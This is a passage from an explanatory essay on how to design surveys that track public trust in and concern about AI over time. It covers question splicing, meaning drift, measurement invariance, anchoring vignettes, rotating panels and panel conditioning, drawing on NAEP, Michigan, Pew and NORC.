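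*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a government panel also blamed the test, noting that pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more questions about their background. But one member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, thought the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics could have harmed weaker readers. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, answered that teaching does not change that fast. Both explanations were plausible, and neither side could prove its case with only the 1984 and 1986 results.

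The staff resolved most of the dispute by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to students in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, so Chall was right that there had been some decline but wrong about its size. The rest of the apparent fall probably arose because the staff had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986, according to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The explanation was never complete, and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 results out of its trend reports. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes the drop "in part" to the order and context of the questions.

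Reading test scores changed when the questions' surroundings changed, even though the questions had correct answers. Opinions about AI are probably easier to move. If a pollster adds questions about deepfakes or layoffs before the trust question one March, measured trust may fall that month for that reason alone. The simplest protection is to ask the core questions before any others about AI.

### Replacing a question

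Pollsters sometimes have to change a question. Smith's first law of studying change is the familiar "not to change the measure", but his second is: "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change." One of his examples is a 1937 Gallup question that asked whether people preferred to get national news from a newspaper or the radio. By the 1950s the question was out of date because it left out television.

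A pollster who rewords a question can *splice* the old and new series. For a time, the pollster gives the old question to a random half of the sample and the new one to the other half. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold the same opinions on average, so the difference between their answers estimates the effect of the rewording. The pollster then subtracts that difference from later readings to compare them with earlier ones.

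Suppose a tracker surveys 1,000 new respondents a month. In January 2027, 38 percent say they trust AI systems. In January 2028 the pollster splits the sample, and trust is 40 percent among the 500 people who get the old question and 46 percent among the 500 who get the new one, so the new wording adds an estimated 6 points. In January 2029 everybody gets the new question, and trust is 50 percent. The raw rise over two years is 12 points, and subtracting the 6 points due to the wording leaves an estimated rise of 6.

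The correction is itself an estimate. With 500 people in each half, the gap has a margin of error of about 6.1 points either way, so the new wording might add 12 points or nothing at all. The readings for 2027 and 2029 have margins of about 3 points each. Independent errors combine as squares:

*margin of the corrected change = √(3.0² + 3.1² + 6.1²) ≈ 7.5 points*

Splicing the results from the old and new questions widens the margin of error, so a 6-point rise could be due to chance in sampling. If the pollster had never changed the question, the margin would have been 4.3 points, and the same rise would have exceeded it.

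Collecting more data later does not cure this. The pollster could average all twelve months of 2027 and all twelve of 2029, which would shrink the ordinary sampling error to almost nothing, but every comparison across the splice would still contain the same 6.1-point uncertainty about the gap. The only cure is to run both questions side by side for longer:

| Months with both questions | Margin on the gap | Margin on a change across the splice |
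|---|---|---|
| Question never changed | none | ±4.3 |
| 1 | ±6.1 | ±7.5 |
| 6 | ±2.5 | ±5.0 |
| 12 | ±1.8 | ±4.7 |

These figures assume simple random samples, and real surveys are somewhat less precise. Running both versions for six months would be enough to distinguish the 6-point rise from chance. Each version would get only half the usual sample during those months, so the monthly readings would be less precise, but the overlap is worth it. The error also grows with each splice. A comparison across two one-month splices would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and a pollster who improved the question every few years would soon have no usable long-run series.

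The method also assumes that the gap is the same size before and after the overlap. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, points out that researchers can check this only by repeating the comparison in other years. The check is worth making because the effect of asking about Bush first on Pew's satisfaction question was 6 points in 2004 and 10 in 2008. To repeat the comparison, an AI tracker could keep giving the old question to a small part of the sample once a year.

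### Freezing the mistakes

The obvious objection is that a pollster who keeps a question the same also keeps its flaws. Pew's definition is an example. It describes AI as learning human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", which was reasonable in 2021, but a definition written in 2026 would also include systems that write text and answer questions.

A mediocre question that never changes is usually better for measuring a trend than a series of good ones. Between 1936 and 1972, American pollsters asked ten times about voting for a woman for president, using five different wordings. Each new wording may have been an improvement, but the changes make it harder to tell how quickly opinion shifted.

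The objection is stronger when a flaw gets worse over time. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, asked about government spending to "halt the rising crime rate". Crime later stopped rising in most years, so the question assumed something false. Its staff began testing alternative wordings on part of the sample in 1984. An AI question that mentions a particular product, or assumes that AI is advancing rapidly, could also become outdated. Smith recommends standard words over fashionable ones, and a designer can catch other flaws by trying several versions on random parts of the sample for a year before choosing one to keep.

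After 1986, NAEP's staff separated the main test, which they revise as teaching changes, from a trend test that keeps the same questions and procedures. Kolen notes that running two programmes is expensive. An opinion survey can combine both in one interview by starting with a few core questions that stay the same, followed by a longer part that the staff can rewrite freely. If a new question proves better than a core one, they can ask both for a year before deciding whether to replace the old one.

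Even NAEP's repeated questions did not all keep measuring the same thing. A science question about acid rain became easier over four tests between 1978 and 1988. Kolen, citing Zwick, attributes this to news coverage of acid rain rather than to better knowledge of science.

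## When the words stay the same and their meaning changes

Suppose people in two countries hold identical views of every AI system. In both, 70 percent trust the software that recommends films and products, and 20 percent trust autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, such as booking and paying for a trip. A pollster asks people in both countries, "Do you trust AI?" In the first country, 80 percent think of recommendation software when they hear "AI" and 20 percent think of agents, so 60 percent say yes. In the second, those shares are reversed, so only 30 percent say yes. The 30-point gap comes entirely from what people take "AI" to mean.

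The same thing can happen in one country over time. *Meaning drift* is a change in what respondents take an unchanged question to be about. In the simplest case, its effect on a series is:

*effect of drift = share of people who switch subject × difference in answers between the two subjects*

If answers about the old and new subjects differ by 40 points, a monthly index moves by 1.6 points when only 4 percent of the public switch from the old subject to the new one. That movement is as large as many of the monthly changes an index is supposed to detect.

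On the same assumption, 35 percent of adults would have had to switch to produce the 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the first of those surveys, so many people may have formed a new idea of AI between the surveys. But only 18 percent of adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Drift could plausibly explain part of the rise, but to explain all of it, many people would have had to change their idea of AI within eight months from news coverage alone.

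### Three kinds of change

Long before pollsters asked the public about chatbots, researchers evaluating training courses gave staff the same questionnaire before and after a course. They could not be sure that the staff understood the questions the same way both times. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in such scores, as Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson explain in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (1980).

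Suppose the bookkeeper rates her trust in AI at 4 out of 5 in 2026 and at 3 in 2028. There are three possible explanations:

- **A change in attitude** (*alpha change*). She has the same systems in mind and relies on them less.
- **A change in the use of the scale** (*beta change*). She relies on her chatbot as much as before, but she has since used a much more reliable program and now reserves a 4 for that.
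- **A change in the subject** (*gamma change*). In 2026 she was thinking of her chatbot, and in 2028 she is thinking of an agent that moves her clients' money.

A change in the subject is what this discussion calls meaning drift. The survey records a 3 in every case.

Bedeian and colleagues proposed a way to detect whether respondents have changed how they use the scale. On two occasions, respondents rate several items both as they are and as they would like them to be. The researcher treats any shift in the ideal ratings as a change in the respondent and not in the world. If somebody's ideal ratings all rise by half a point, the researcher adds half a point to that person's earlier ratings of actual conditions before comparing them with the later ones. If the two sets of ideal ratings barely correlate, the respondent may have understood the items differently the second time.

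The idea is clever but suits AI poorly. After a scandal, somebody might sincerely want to rely on AI less, and the procedure would misclassify this new preference as a change in the scale or the subject. It also requires several items and two interviews with the same person. When researchers later compared procedures for separating the three kinds of change, some led to different conclusions.

### Testing whether answers are comparable

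The modern approach is to test for *measurement invariance*. A set of questions is invariant if people with the same attitude would give the same answers in every round, apart from chance. Researchers usually test this with several questions about one attitude and a model in which every answer has three parts:

*answer = starting level + strength × attitude + noise*

The starting level is how favourably people tend to answer a particular question, whatever their attitude. Some questions are simply easier to agree with than others. The strength is how far the answer moves when the attitude moves. Invariance has four levels, and each adds a requirement to the one above it:

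| Level | What must be the same in both rounds | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | Only the broad structure of opinion |
| Metric | Also the strength of each question | Relationships, such as how closely trust goes with use |
| Scalar | Also the starting level of each question | Average attitudes, and therefore a trend |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise in each question | The spread of the raw scores as well |

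To test a level, researchers fit the model to both rounds twice, first letting the relevant numbers differ between rounds and then forcing them to be equal. If the model fits much worse when the numbers are equal, the questions fail at that level. Under a common rule of thumb, a drop of up to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale of fit is acceptable.

A tracker needs scalar invariance because it compares averages. Suppose it asks three questions that reflect trust equally strongly: whether people rely on AI's answers, follow its advice and let it complete tasks for them. Between two rounds, the scores for answers and advice stay the same while the score for tasks falls by 12 points. A change in underlying trust would have moved all three scores, so the test for scalar invariance would probably fail, and the researchers would know which question to investigate.

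Suppose that all three scores fall by 12 points because people now take "AI" to mean agents. In the model, this is indistinguishable from a loss of trust, so the questions pass the test. Although the test is good at detecting a change in one question, it is bad at detecting a change in a word that all the questions share, which is the greater danger for an AI index. Researchers also cannot run the test on a single question, such as Pew's about concern and excitement.

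### Refrigerators, good times and chatbots

Michigan's questions are much less likely to change in meaning. The one about household goods gives examples, including a refrigerator, a stove and a television. Refrigerators from 1960 and 2026 differ in many ways, but both keep food cold, and the buyer faces much the same decision. Buying a television has changed more, because it used to be a major purchase and many households can now buy a small set without much planning, but people still understand what a television is.

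"Good times" is vaguer. In a recession people may think mainly of jobs, and during inflation mainly of prices. *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the preliminary results for November 2026, about 57 percent of Michigan's respondents complained without prompting that high prices had eroded their living standards, up from 46 percent in February. People's reasons have changed more than the subject has, because someone worried about prices and someone worried about layoffs are both judging whether households can live well.

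The meaning of "AI" has changed faster. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2018 survey, Americans gave similar answers about which products used the technology whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*Americans and AI 2026*). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 percent, images and videos at 7 percent, and generative AI and language models at 6 percent. Three percent named search engines, and fewer than one in 200 named AI agents.

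The two surveys asked different things, so they cannot show how many people stopped thinking of robots. But chatbots like today's were hardly available to the public in 2018, which means that much of what people now think of first when they hear "AI" is new. Agents could become as familiar as chatbots, and answers to a general trust question could then change a good deal even if nobody changed their opinion of chatbots or agents.

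Pew had never asked this question before, so nobody knows what respondents had in mind in December 2022, when the rise in concern began. A tracker that starts today should ask the question in its first round, because researchers can't recover the information later.

### Whether a definition helps

One remedy is to tell respondents what "AI" means. Dreksler and colleagues note that without a definition, it may be unclear how people interpreted a question. But the wording of a definition can influence the answers, and people who read the results later may not know that respondents saw one.

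Two trends in Pew Research Center's data suggest that a change in what people mean by "AI" can considerably affect survey results. Pew has asked five times how often people interact with AI. The share who said at least several times a day fell from about 28 percent in December 2022 to 22 percent in February 2024, then rose to 27 percent that August. The drop probably reflects a change in what people counted as AI rather than a decline in use, since the share who had ever used ChatGPT was growing.

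Pew used to include its definition of AI, which gave recognising speech and pictures as examples, with a question about how much people had heard about AI. It asked that question in December 2022 and August 2024 but lists no result for it in February 2024. People who had just read about speech recognition may have counted their phone's voice assistant as AI, while those who hadn't may have counted only chatbots. Other differences between the surveys could also have produced the dip, and part of the later rise must be real growth. If the definition was the main cause, it affected answers even to a question about people's own daily habits.

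In February 2026, Pew dropped its definition of AI, which mentioned speech and pictures. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 48 percent, compared with 47 percent in June 2025, so the change had no obvious effect on that question. It may matter more for the question about concern and excitement, which used to follow the definition. If Pew also left the definition out in June 2026, the latest reading of concern is the first since 2022 from people who answered without reading it first.

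A definition of AI that lists examples goes out of date quickly. One based on what the technology does, such as "computer systems that do tasks that normally need human thinking", would last longer, but people's idea of which tasks need human thinking changes once machines do those tasks routinely. A respondent who reads a definition may still answer with a chatbot from that morning's news in mind.

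Definitions work better for narrow subjects. In the February survey, Pew described thermostats that use AI to learn a household's heating and cooling patterns, then asked people with a thermostat whether theirs did this. Thirteen percent said yes. For doorbells that recognise a person or a package, the figure among owners was 27 percent. Respondents can check descriptions like these against a device they own. They can't check a definition of AI as a whole in the same way, so it is probably better to leave the general word undefined in a tracking survey and find out what people mean by it.

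### Ways to detect drift

The cheapest tool is an open question about what kind of AI people were thinking of, as Pew asked, or why they answered as they did. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has asked 11 new people a day since April 2024 how far they agree that "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and has invited them to explain their answer in one to three sentences. By the end of May 2026, 5,965 of the 8,551 respondents had done so.

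Jones suspected that people were mentioning water and electricity more often, and a search of the explanations confirmed it. The odds of a mention rose about 6.5-fold each year. If 1 percent of explanations mentioned them one year, about 6 percent would the next. Jones also expects the four themes researchers found in such answers in 2021 (exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic) to become inadequate. The respondents are an opt-in sample, but that matters less for spotting a new topic than for measuring how widespread it is.

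The reasons people give for their answers are not enough to show whether they still mean the same thing by "AI". A person who opposes AI because of its water use may have learned a new fact about the same systems, which is a change in attitude, or may now be thinking of the data centre outside town instead of the software. It is therefore better to ask people what they had in mind as well as why they gave their answer.

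With both, a pollster can hold the mix of subjects constant, much as statisticians hold a basket of goods constant to measure inflation. In the two imaginary countries, giving equal weight to people who think of recommendation software and people who think of agents produces 45 percent trust in each country, correctly showing no difference. The correction can go wrong if attitudes influence what comes to mind. Someone may think of *The Terminator* because they have come to fear AI, and holding the share of such people constant would then hide a real loss of trust.

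Another tool from cross-country research is *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. For *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office.

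Respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. One supported an opposition candidate who was about to win, and another could not vote and suffered in silence. Everyone rated the same five people, so differences in those ratings showed how respondents used the scale. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the imaginary people, the result reversed. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the man who suffered in silence.

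The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. King and colleagues state that they correct for differences in how people use the answer options, but assume that people understand the question itself in the same way. So in its original form, the method detects changes in how people use the scale but does not address meaning drift.

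An AI tracker would need to adapt it by using two sorts of description. One would be about people, for example: "Maria copies a chatbot's answers onto her tax return without checking them." Respondents would rate how much Maria trusts the chatbot. Her behaviour never changes, so if the ratings change, people are using the scale differently. The other would be about systems, for example: "A program fills in a person's tax return and sends it off without asking." Respondents would rate their own trust in that program. This is not an anchor in King and colleagues' sense, because people's real opinion of the program can change, but it fixes the subject. Together the two would help to identify the cause when trust in "AI" falls:

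| Trust in "AI" | Trust in the described systems | Ratings of the described people | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Meaning drift |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Change in attitude |
| Falls | Falls | Fall | Change in the use of the scale |

Real results would be harder to interpret because all three changes can happen at once. The extra questions also take time, but King and colleagues point out that researchers can include vignettes in only some rounds or give them to a random part of the sample. If a tracker gave them to 250 people a month, a percentage near 50 would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way for one month and about 2 points for a full year. Researchers could then detect substantial drift from one year to the next but could not explain a single month's reading.

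For some subjects, researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking answers against outside records, but no such records exist for trust. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the vignette method, gives the example of comparing people's reports of having voted with public records.

A simpler option is to ask about named tasks. Dreksler and colleagues describe MeMo:KI, the German tracker, which surveyed about a thousand people in each regular round and asked where AI should be used and which tasks it could do at all. One of the British government trackers asked about facial recognition. In its February survey, Pew Research Center found that 42 percent of chatbot users had used one to get medical advice. "Medical advice" will mean roughly the same in 2036, even if the program that gives it is very different. If people then trust AI's medical advice more because it has improved, their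 attitude has really changed, and a tracker should record that. The drawback is limited coverage, since trust in medical advice is weak evidence of trust in an agent with access to a bank account, and the list will miss whatever people start using AI for next.

### AI in Michigan's own interviews

Michigan's open answers already show how quickly people's associations with AI can change. The share of consumers who mentioned AI unprompted rose from almost none in mid-2025 to about 13 percent by July 2026, and their associations varied. Besides the hopes for investments and the fears for jobs, some worried about young people's chances of finding work, energy use or the effect of data centres on their communities, Hsu told the University of Michigan.

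Ehsan writes that Hsu also reported comments showing "growing anxiety over a possible AI bubble" in the preliminary November results, which came from interviews held between 20 October and 2 November. The outlet trend reported that Hsu repeated the remark when the final results came out on 20 November. Sentiment among consumers with the most money in stocks had fallen 5 percent in the preliminary results, while the headline index rose from 48.0 to 51.0.

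These respondents thought of "AI" at least partly as something on the stock market. A bubble means investors have paid too much, which can happen even if the systems work very well, so someone could trust a chatbot completely and still fear for their retirement savings. If a pollster had asked that person in November whether they were concerned about AI, they might have said "yes" because they were worried about share prices. A year earlier, the same answer would more probably have been about jobs or misinformation.

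Michigan didn't report what percentage of consumers made the comments about a bubble, so it might be 2 percent or 10. Its staff could count these comments, as they do complaints about high prices. The 13 percent also doesn't show that the meaning of Michigan's own questions has changed, because a person who predicts bad times because they expect AI to cause layoffs is still answering about the economy. An AI survey is more vulnerable to such a change because its subject is AI, which is what changed in these comments.

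### Comparing answers ten years apart

A sceptic could accept all these tools and still reject any comparison over a decade. By 2036 the systems described in 2026 may be obsolete, and people will judge them against whatever replaced them, so the ratings will no longer provide a fixed reference point. People will still use the word "AI", but for things that did not exist when the series began. A fall in the index from 100 to 80 would then compare attitudes to two different technologies.

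The usual reply is that people's reactions to whatever "AI" now means are worth tracking, because voters, customers and legislators respond to the word as they currently understand it. Pollsters have asked Americans for generations whether they approve of the president, and the series is useful even though the president changes. The economy has also changed greatly since 1946, and the Michigan survey still includes questions about good and bad times.

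The comparison with the president is only partly convincing, because all respondents on a given day have the same president in mind, and the pollster can print the name on the chart. Asked about AI on the same day in February 2026, one respondent thought of a chatbot and another of a robot from a film. People at least judge the economy by results that stay much the same, such as whether they have work and can pay their bills. An AI tracker can partly make up for this by publishing what respondents were thinking of alongside each year's readings.

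A general question asked in the same words for ten years can support the claim that Americans have become less favourable to what they call AI, but not the claim that they trust AI systems less than they did. A politician deciding whether to run on the issue wants to know the first, while an engineer or a regulator would want to know the second.

To support the second claim, a tracker has to gradually change which systems it describes. Dreksler and colleagues call AI a "shape-shifting topic" and recommend consistent questions along with modules that researchers can rotate. A tracker could replace one or two of its ten descriptions each year, after respondents had rated the old and new ones in the same rounds. Neighbouring years would then share most of their descriptions. Researchers could link the yearly changes into a longer series, but each link would add uncertainty, as a splice does.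 After ten years, the series would consist of fairly reliable short comparisons, but its first and last years might share no descriptions.

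## Interviewing some people again: the rotating panel

Even if a question keeps its meaning, the result depends on who answers. Besides the repeated cross-section and the rotating panel, researchers can use a permanent panel, whose members answer surveys for years. The choice matters because national opinion can change both when individuals change their minds and when the population changes, as some adults die and other people turn 18 or move to the country.

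| Design | Change in the population | Change within persons |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section | Yes | No |
| Permanent panel | Only while the members still resemble the public | Yes, over many years |
| Rotating panel | Yes | Yes, but only while each person stays |

All three designs are in use. The Census Bureau ran its Household Pulse Survey as a repeated cross-section from April 2020 to September 2024, when it began turning the survey into a panel (*Household Pulse Survey Technical Documentation*). Pew Research Center used its permanent panel, the American Trends Panel, for its June 2026 survey on AI (*Methodology*, 2026).

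### Michigan's schedule

Michigan's staff kept the return interviews at six and twelve months when they moved the survey to the web (Hsu 2026, *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*). They aimed for 125 new and 90 returning respondents a week, and assumed that 3 percent of new invitees and 48 percent of returning ones would respond, according to Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on the 2024 technical report. At those rates, they would need about 4,200 invitations to get 125 new interviews and fewer than 200 to get 90 return interviews.

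Michigan's staff probably plan a third interview only with people who gave a second, and expect fewer than one new respondent in four to complete all three. If 48 percent of 125 new respondents come back after six months, that makes 60 second interviews, and if 48 percent of those people come back six months later, that makes 29 third interviews. The total of 89 is almost exactly the planned 90.

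### What the overlap does for precision

When researchers compare two samples of strangers, one sample may contain more worriers than the other by sheer luck. When they compare the same people twice, the luck of the draw is the same both times and mostly cancels. For two rounds of equal size, the variance of the measured change is:

*variance of change = (2σ²/n) × (1 − fρ)*

*n* is the number of respondents in each round, *σ²* is the variance of a single answer, *f* is the share of respondents interviewed in both rounds and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two answers. For a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, *σ²* is 0.25. With 1,000 respondents per round and no overlap, the variance of the change between rounds is 0.0005, which gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points. With 40 percent overlap and a correlation of 0.6, the term in brackets becomes 0.76 and the margin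 falls to 3.8 points.

A correlation of 0.6 means that one person in five switches sides between the two interviews. Many people formed their opinions about AI recently and may switch more often. If three in ten switched, the correlation would be 0.4 and the margin 4.0 points, so the overlap would reduce the margin very little.

These margins assume simple random samples. In practice, pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population, and this makes the results less precise. The *design effect* is the factor by which such features multiply the variance. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* gives a design effect of 1.81 for a survey of 1,144 adults in January 2026, which was therefore only as precise as a simple random sample of about 630. Margins grow with the square root of the design effect, in this case by about a third:

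| Share of respondents in common | Margin on a change, simple random samples | Margin with a design effect of 1.81 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±4.4 | ±5.9 |
| 40 percent | ±3.8 | ±5.1 |
| 90 percent | ±3.0 | ±4.0 |
| Everyone | ±2.8 | ±3.7 |

Michigan's monthly samples have an overlap of about 40 percent only when they are six months apart. About 13 percent of December's respondents were also interviewed the previous December, and none were interviewed in November. A rotating panel of this kind therefore measures the monthly change, which gets the headlines, no more precisely than a repeated cross-section does.

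An AI tracker of Michigan's size would therefore miss most monthly movements. A real change as large as the margin of error has only an even chance of exceeding it in the data. Opinion would have to move by about 6 points from one month to the next, or by more than 8 with NORC's design effect, for the tracker to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured in 2023 had been spread evenly over the seven and a half months, it would have come to less than 2 points a month. No single monthly comparison could have established the rise, but a comparison across six months would have, because the difference would have been about 11 points.

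Shrinking the monthly margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 interviews a month, even with simple random samples. Comparing three-month averages is cheaper and gives a margin of about 2.5 points, or 3.4 with the design effect, but a sudden change takes longer to show up.

Another solution is to interview people again sooner. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York interviews about 1,300 people a month for its Survey of Consumer Expectations and keeps each person for up to twelve months in a row. About 150 are new each month, so nearly 90 percent of respondents carry over from one month to the next. This makes estimates of monthly change more precise, but frequent interviews can alter people's answers.

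### Who changed their minds

According to Hsu, about one in five of Michigan's returning respondents in recent years named a different political affiliation than they had before. The national shares changed little by comparison. Before the web transition began in April 2024, the share of telephone respondents who called themselves Republicans stayed between 23 and 29 percent. Anyone who saw only the monthly percentages might have thought that people rarely changed their affiliation.

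Some of the switching is probably noise, since a person who leans slightly towards a party may call herself a member one day and an independent the next. A third interview helps to separate this noise from real change. If people waver around a settled position, their answers twelve months apart should agree about as often as their answers six months apart. If their positions are changing, the answers twelve months apart should agree less often.

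Interviewing people again could help show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are quicker to start using it. NORC measured trust only once, so it left this question open. It did record a fall in non-users in 2025, which means that about a quarter of them started using AI within seven months. At that pace, a tracker with Michigan's schedule would interview roughly 400 people a year who had started since their previous interview. If they had already trusted AI more than other non-users did, trust probably came first. If their trust rose only after they started, familiarity is the more likely explanation, although something else, such as a new job, could have caused both.

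### When the interview changes the answers

*Panel conditioning* is a change in people's answers caused by having been surveyed before. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the New York Fed's survey. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (2023), tracked individuals' forecasts across interviews, using only people who completed all twelve so that dropout would not distort the comparison. Forecasts of inflation over the next year were 1.2 percentage points lower in the second interview than in the first, and 2.6 points lower by the twelfth. Consumers usually overestimate inflation, so the forecasts also became more accurate.

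The European Central Bank's survey has a similar problem. *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Gautier and Montornès, 2025) analysed more than 950,000 responses from 11 countries and found that expected inflation was about 2 percentage points lower after a year of monthly interviews. Respondents also came to expect lower unemployment and faster growth. Their expectations for their own income and spending did not change significantly.

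Kim and Binder think the most likely explanation is that the first interview makes people pay attention to inflation. They also consider whether people's beliefs stay the same and they just get better at putting a number on them. In that case their later answers are more trustworthy, but if people are learning about inflation, returning respondents no longer represent a public that has never taken the survey. Fatigue may contribute too. Gautier and Montornès could attribute only about half of the effect to better forecasting, and found that experienced respondents were more likely to choose easy answers, such as that prices would not change.

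The New York Fed's researchers argued that conditioning would cancel out of their trend because people join and leave at a steady rate, which keeps the mix of new and experienced respondents the same. Kim and Binder's evidence goes against this, because the effect varied with events. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, new respondents expected inflation of 11.5 percent on average, while returning ones expected 2.4 percent. When the oil price halved between July 2014 and February 2015, returning respondents lowered their expectations by only 0.27 points. New respondents' forecasts reacted about 50 percent more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced. A survey made up only of experienced respondents would have missed much of the public's reaction.

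Michigan's long gaps between interviews seem to limit how much the first interview affects later answers. Kim and Binder compared first interviews with second ones six months later and found an average difference of only 0.3 points. But returning respondents' inflation forecasts were about 0.8 points lower than new respondents' in 1982 and about 0.4 points higher in 2021, when inflation was rising and better-informed people raised their forecasts.

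### Whether AI questions are more exposed

Conditioning would probably be stronger in a survey about AI. The effect on inflation forecasts was largest among people who knew or cared least about inflation, and many adults have little experience of AI. After the interview, someone who has never used a chatbot can also try one that evening for free, which is a stronger experience than reading an article about consumer prices. Others might start noticing AI news they would otherwise have skipped.

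On the other hand, questions about trust and concern have no right answer that people can look up, as inflation forecasts do. Kim and Binder cite a study of the General Social Survey in which only about 12 percent of the core questions showed a detectable effect of earlier interviews, when about 5 percent would by chance alone. However, its respondents waited two years between interviews. News about AI is also so common that another questionnaire may add little to what people already hear.

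Repeat interviews probably most affect answers about AI's effect on the country, because those questions resemble the ones on inflation and unemployment. Questions about a person's own job resemble those on personal income, where answers hardly changed. The effect on general trust is harder to predict and could go in either direction, since trying a chatbot may raise trust while reading about AI may raise concern.

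Unlike an established survey, a new tracker on Michigan's schedule would have no returning respondents for its first six months. They would make up about 32 percent of the sample for the next six months and about 42 percent from the second year. If having been interviewed before raised trust by 5 points, the published figure would rise by 1.6 points in the seventh month and another half a point in the thirteenth, even if public opinion hadn't changed. The effect might later fade as more people got used to AI, which would lower the index by up to 2 points, again even if opinion hadn't changed. Ricottone's *Survey of Consumers* reports that the share of returning respondents also varies from month to month in Michigan's own survey.

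The remedy is to publish the answers of first-time respondents as a separate series. Michigan's targets imply about 540 first-time respondents a month. That is too few for a reliable monthly reading, but a year of data is enough to measure the gap between new and returning respondents to within about 2 points. Kim and Binder also suggest leaving more time between interviews, and recruiting more new people each round but inviting only some of them back.

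### People who leave

Returning respondents may also differ from new ones because some people are more likely to agree to return. In an AI survey, people who dislike the subject may tire of it first. If the public were evenly divided on trusting AI, and 55 percent of those who trust it came back each time but only 41 percent of those who do not, the survey would still meet Michigan's planned return rate of 48 percent. But 57 percent of the people at their second interview would trust AI, and 64 percent of those at their third. Before weighting, the whole sample would show 54 percent trust instead of 50. Weighting by age and education would correct this only to the extent that those traits explain who leaves.

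The rotating design limits dropout bias because everyone leaves after the third interview and new people keep joining. *Response Burden and Panel Attrition* mentions rotating panels among the designs that statisticians use against this bias in budget and labour-force surveys. In a permanent panel, the bias can continue for years unless the staff recruit enough suitable replacements.

Dropout from permanent panels is also easy to overlook. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) gives the example of a firm that invites 100,000 households. 10,000 join, but 7,000 of those later stop answering without formally quitting. If the firm surveys only the remaining 3,000 and 60 percent respond, it can report a response rate of 6 percent by multiplying the 10 percent who joined by the 60 percent who responded. If it also counts the households that stopped answering,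 the rate is 1.8 percent.

NORC retires members who persistently fail to respond and leaves them out of most of its studies. For the January survey, it reported that 24.9 percent of households had joined the panel and 31.0 percent of invited members had completed the survey. The overall response rate it reported, 7.7 percent, is the product of these two figures, so it does not account for people who have since left the panel unless the 24.9 percent already does.

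About 10 percent of Michigan's web respondents give no political affiliation. Hsu explains that some of them quit before reaching that question, which comes near the end of the interview. This is another reason to put an AI tracker's core questions first.

### Americans on AI

*Americans on AI*, a project of Athena Insights that began in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a monthly Michigan survey of AI. Every two weeks, NORC asks 1,000 to 2,000 adults from AmeriSpeak, its standing probability panel, a consistent set of questions (Herbert, 2026). Two rounds a month would give 2,000 to 4,000 interviews. At NORC's January design effect, the margin of error on a month-to-month change would be roughly 3 to 4 points, compared with almost 6 for a survey of Michigan's size.

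NORC draws a new sample for each round from a permanent panel. It has recruited more than 85,000 people aged 13 and over since 2014, and over 70,000 of them remain available. Herbert does not state how soon the same person can be selected again. For the Omnibus, a survey it runs on the same panel every two weeks, NORC excludes anyone who completed either of the last two rounds. If *Americans on AI* follows a similar rule, consecutive rounds share no respondents. Even without such a rule, a random draw of 1,500 people from 20,000 regularly active members would include only about 7 or 8 percent of the people from any earlier round. For measuring change, this is close to a repeated cross-section, and the people who do answer twice do so at irregular intervals.

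Michigan's new respondents have never taken its survey, whereas everyone on AmeriSpeak has agreed to answer surveys regularly. Some members have already answered questions about AI, because NORC asked about it on the Omnibus three times in 2025. Conditioning could also build up for longer, because the share of experienced respondents levels off after a year on Michigan's schedule but can keep growing on a standing panel for as long as members are likelier to be selected a second time than newcomers are to join. *Americans on AI* would conduct 1,500 interviews every two weeks, or 39,000 a year. That is about two for each of 20,000 active members, so by its second year most respondents might have seen the questions before.

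NORC can identify those people because it knows which surveys each member has completed. Athena Insights could therefore publish first-time respondents' answers separately, and ask NORC to re-interview a random sample of each round's respondents after six months. The present design seems to lack planned re-interviews, and adding them would cost little because the respondents are already on the panel.

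## Changing how people are reached: the 2024 move from telephone to web

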